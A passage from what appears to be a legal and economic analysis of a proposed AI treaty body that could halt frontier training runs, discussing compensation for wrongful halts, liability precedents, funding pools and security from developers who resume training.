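The rules are simpler in disputes between companies. In England, a party that asks for a temporary injunction normally has to promise to pay the other side's losses if the court later decides it should not have granted the order. American federal courts require security in advance, under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. To recover its losses, the restrained party usually doesn't have to show that anyone acted unreasonably, although in America it can rarely recover more than the security.

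Public authorities often don't have to provide security or promise compensation. In the United States, Rule 65(c) exempts the federal government from providing security. In the leading English case, the government ordered Hoffmann-La Roche to cut the prices of the tranquillisers Librium and Valium, and the company said it would ignore the order while it challenged it in court. In 1974 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made the company charge the lower prices in the meantime. It did not require the government to promise compensation, because the government was enforcing the law rather than protecting a commercial interest.

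A halting body would probably claim the same exemption. A rival state that seeks a stay to keep training stopped has a weaker claim to the exemption, because its own developers gain from the delay. The treaty could require that state to promise compensation if its appeal fails, as a company would have to. A poor country with a real fear of the AI system should be able to ask the judges to waive this requirement, since it might otherwise be unable to afford an appeal that has merit.

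### Suing the EU for an unlawful restriction

EU law makes EU institutions liable for damage, but on narrow terms. The leading case is *Bergaderm*, brought by a company that made a sun oil containing essence of bergamot. In 1995 the European Commission limited the amount of psoralens, chemicals found in the essence, because it feared they caused cancer. The company went into liquidation and sued, arguing that the Commission had misjudged the science.

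The Court of Justice rejected the claim in 2000. It held that a claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give it rights, and that the breach directly caused its loss. If an institution has wide discretion, a breach is serious enough only if the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that discretion, but an ordinary breach may be enough if it has little or no discretion.

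A body that can halt any run with "worrisome" capabilities, as in the MIRI draft, has very wide discretion, so developers would almost never recover under this test. They would have a better chance if the body halted a run that was plainly below a numerical threshold or missed a fixed deadline. The wording of the halt power would therefore determine much of the body's liability, even if nobody considered compensation when drafting it.

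Proving that the breach caused the loss can be just as difficult. In 2013 the Commission stopped the delivery company UPS from buying its competitor TNT. EU judges later annulled that decision because the Commission had not shown UPS the final version of an economic model it relied on. By then FedEx had bought TNT. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion. In 2022 the General Court agreed that the breach was serious but awarded nothing, because UPS had not proved that it would have completed the purchase if the Commission had followed the proper procedure.

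A developer might win its appeal on procedural grounds, for example because the halting body skipped a hearing. If the body had good evidence of danger, a proper hearing might have led to the same halt, and it would be odd to pay the developer as though its system had been safe. Compensation could instead cover only the time that the faulty procedure added to the halt, which might be a few weeks or none.

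### Losses a developer could prove

Idle chips are the easiest loss to measure. In the earlier example they cost $288 million over 60 days, and contracts and usage logs could support most of that figure. Staff time, cancelled deliveries and the cost of restarting the run should also leave records.

In the same example, the lost lead was worth $2 billion, and no log would record that loss. The developer would have to prove what the finished model would have earned, how long it would have stayed ahead and how much of its competitors' progress was due to the halt. It would at least have better accounts than the owner of the *Norstar*, including sales figures from earlier models. But the halting body could answer that the run might have failed or that customers might have preferred another model. If the judges awarded compensation only for the idle chips, the developer would recover about 13%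 of its loss.

Shipping contracts deal with uncertain losses from delay by setting the compensation in advance. If a company that hires a ship keeps it in port too long, it pays an agreed daily rate, called demurrage, and the owner does not have to prove its actual loss. An AI treaty could set a similar rate for each chip. At $2 per chip per hour, compensation for 100,000 chips would be $4.8 million a day. The treaty could add a fixed percentage for the developer's lost lead when the halt stops one developer and leaves its competitors free to train.

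A fixed rate would sometimes pay far too little to a developer in a close race and far too much to one whose run was already failing. Overpaying is the more awkward mistake, because a developer with a failing run might welcome a halt that it expected the judges to reverse. Limiting the rate to roughly what the developer can show it spent would reduce this temptation, but it would leave most of the value of a lost lead uncompensated.

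A wrong finding may also damage a developer's reputation. If an EU country revokes a ship's detention after an appeal, it must correct the published information within 24 hours. This matters to owners because a ship detained more than twice within two or three years, depending on its flag, can lose access to EU ports. A halting body could similarly withdraw a trigger finding within a day of its rejection on appeal, and not count it against the developer's next run. This would cost almost nothing and might matter to the developer's customers.

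### Who would pay

A right to compensation is worth little if nobody has to pay. International organisations are usually immune from claims in national courts. For this reason, an American appeals court in 2016 upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit against the United Nations over the cholera epidemic in Haiti.

Suing the member states instead is unlikely to work. The International Tin Council, which bought and sold tin to steady its price, ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and traders. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the member states did not have to pay its debts. The members later settled for much less than the creditors had claimed. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, took a similar approach in its 2011 articles on international organisations. Under these articles, a state is not responsible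 for an organisation's wrongful act just because it is a member, though it can accept responsibility.

States can agree otherwise in a treaty. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the International Seabed Authority liable to mining contractors for damage from its wrongful acts, and an AI treaty could include a similar rule. If it allowed only states to claim, as in the *Norstar* case, it should also require the claiming state to pass any compensation on to the developer.

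The money could come from a levy on developers. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds work similarly, collecting contributions from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea and paying victims of tanker spills. If the treaty covered five million chips running all year at $2 an hour each, they would cost $87.6 billion a year. A levy of about 0.3% of that would pay for the idle chips in one wrongful 60-day halt each year, and a levy of about 2.6% would also cover the lost lead.

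A levy would make the halted developer's competitors, who gained from the halt, pay part of the compensation. But the halted developer would also pay into the pool, and the pool would have little money if the first halt came soon after the levy began.

State guarantees would cover losses from the first day, because each government would already have promised to pay a fixed share. They depend on governments keeping that promise, even though the money may go to a foreign developer they wanted to stop. If shares were proportional to computing capacity, the United States and China would owe most of the money, and either could refuse to pay a developer from the other country. Guarantees therefore seem most useful as temporary backing while a levy fills the pool. Any security that states lodge against penalties when they join could also back these guarantees.

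### Whether liability would make the halting body timid

A halting body that had to pay compensation for wrongful halts would gain no money from justified ones, however much harm they prevented. If its annual budget were $500 million, one reversed halt costing $2.29 billion would use up more than four years of that budget. Its officials might therefore hesitate to halt a system even if they thought it could do $50 billion in damage.

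Courts have sometimes declined to hold regulators liable for losses, out of concern that liability would make them too cautious. In 1999 the European Commission blocked the travel company Airtours from buying a competitor, and EU judges annulled the decision in 2002 because its economic reasoning was poor. Airtours, by then called MyTravel, sued for damages and lost in 2008. The judges reasoned that liability for ordinary mistakes might deter the Commission from doing its job. The UK Supreme Court gave a similar reason in 2013 for letting a financial regulator freeze a suspected fraudster's assets without promising compensation.

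On the other hand, a body that pays nothing for mistaken halts may order them carelessly. Its officials would expect blame for allowing a disaster but might expect none for stopping a safe run for two months, so they would have little reason to repeat a doubtful test before issuing the order or to hurry the review afterwards. Developers and their governments would also be more likely to accept a strong halt power if they knew somebody would pay for its misuse.

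Ship detention offers only weak evidence on which danger is greater. Port authorities have been liable for undue detentions for years and still detain hundreds of ships a year, which suggests that formal liability does not stop inspectors from detaining ships. But owners seem to recover compensation so rarely that inspectors may hardly think about liability, so the figures are little help in predicting the effects of a generous compensation scheme.

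A shared pool could separate the developer's compensation from the halting body's incentives. The pool would pay the developer at the agreed rate whenever the reviewing body ruled that the trigger finding was wrong, even if no one had been careless. The halting body would contribute only a small, capped amount, perhaps 1% of its annual budget for each wrongful halt, and would have to publish an explanation of the mistake. If the reviewing body found that officials had acted in bad faith or ignored their own test results, it could raise the compensation above the agreed rate.

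### Security from a developer that resumes training

The reviewing body might instead let the developer resume training if the developer posts security to cover harm from a wrongful resumption. This can work for ships because, when a court releases a ship against a bond, the authorities usually stand to lose at most a fine or the value of the ship. The possible harm from an AI system may far exceed any security the developer could post.

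In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained why deterrence is weaker when a party is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages a court might award. Such a party can lose no more than its assets, however much harm it causes. It therefore takes too little care and engages too much in dangerous activities. It also has little reason to buy insurance for harm it could not have paid for itself.

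In terms of the earlier example, a developer that thinks only about money will resume training if

B > q × min(H, A)

B is what the developer gains by resuming, q is the chance of harm, H is the size of the harm, and A is the value of the developer's assets. The term min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A.

Suppose resuming training saves the developer the $2.29 billion cost of the halt but carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the developer should wait. But if it has only $100 billion in assets, it expects to pay only $1 billion, and resuming looks profitable. If the court could collect only a $5 billion security lodged in advance, the developer's expected cost would fall to $50 million. The security would have to exceed $229 billion to deter it.

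Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule. A party that takes proper care owes nothing, so it may take that care even if its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm it could cause. This helps little here, because training the system at all may be the dangerous act.

Insurance raises the limit but does not remove it. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a common pool. Together these provide about $16 billion, roughly a sixtieth of the harm in the example. In the worst outcomes that MIRI fears, there might be no surviving victims to compensate.

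The treaty could make the developer forfeit its security if it lost the appeal, whether or not any harm had occurred. If the halt had a 70% chance of being upheld, a security of about $3.3 billion would cancel the $2.29 billion gain. This sum is much more realistic, but it would serve as a price for continuing to train and would not cover the damage from a disaster. It would also barely deter a developer that was confident of winning, even if that confidence might be misplaced. A developer that saw only a 10% chance of losing would resume training unless the security exceeded about $23 billion.

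Security is more useful when the possible loss is limited. A developer might deposit money to cover the cost of extra inspections or a small breach of the rules for storing a halted model. For larger dangers, the shipping rules rely on a sanction that does not depend on the owner's wealth. Authorities may let a defective ship sail to a repair yard, but if it doesn't go there, the amended directive bars it from every EU port for at least a year. According to the Paris MoU, inspectors banned only four ships for failing to go to the repair yard between 2016 and 2018, compared with 73 for repeated detentions.

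A treaty could likewise refuse new training runs to a developer that broke the conditions for resuming one. This would deter a company that depends on training a new model every few months, but it would do less to deter a government that needed only one model.
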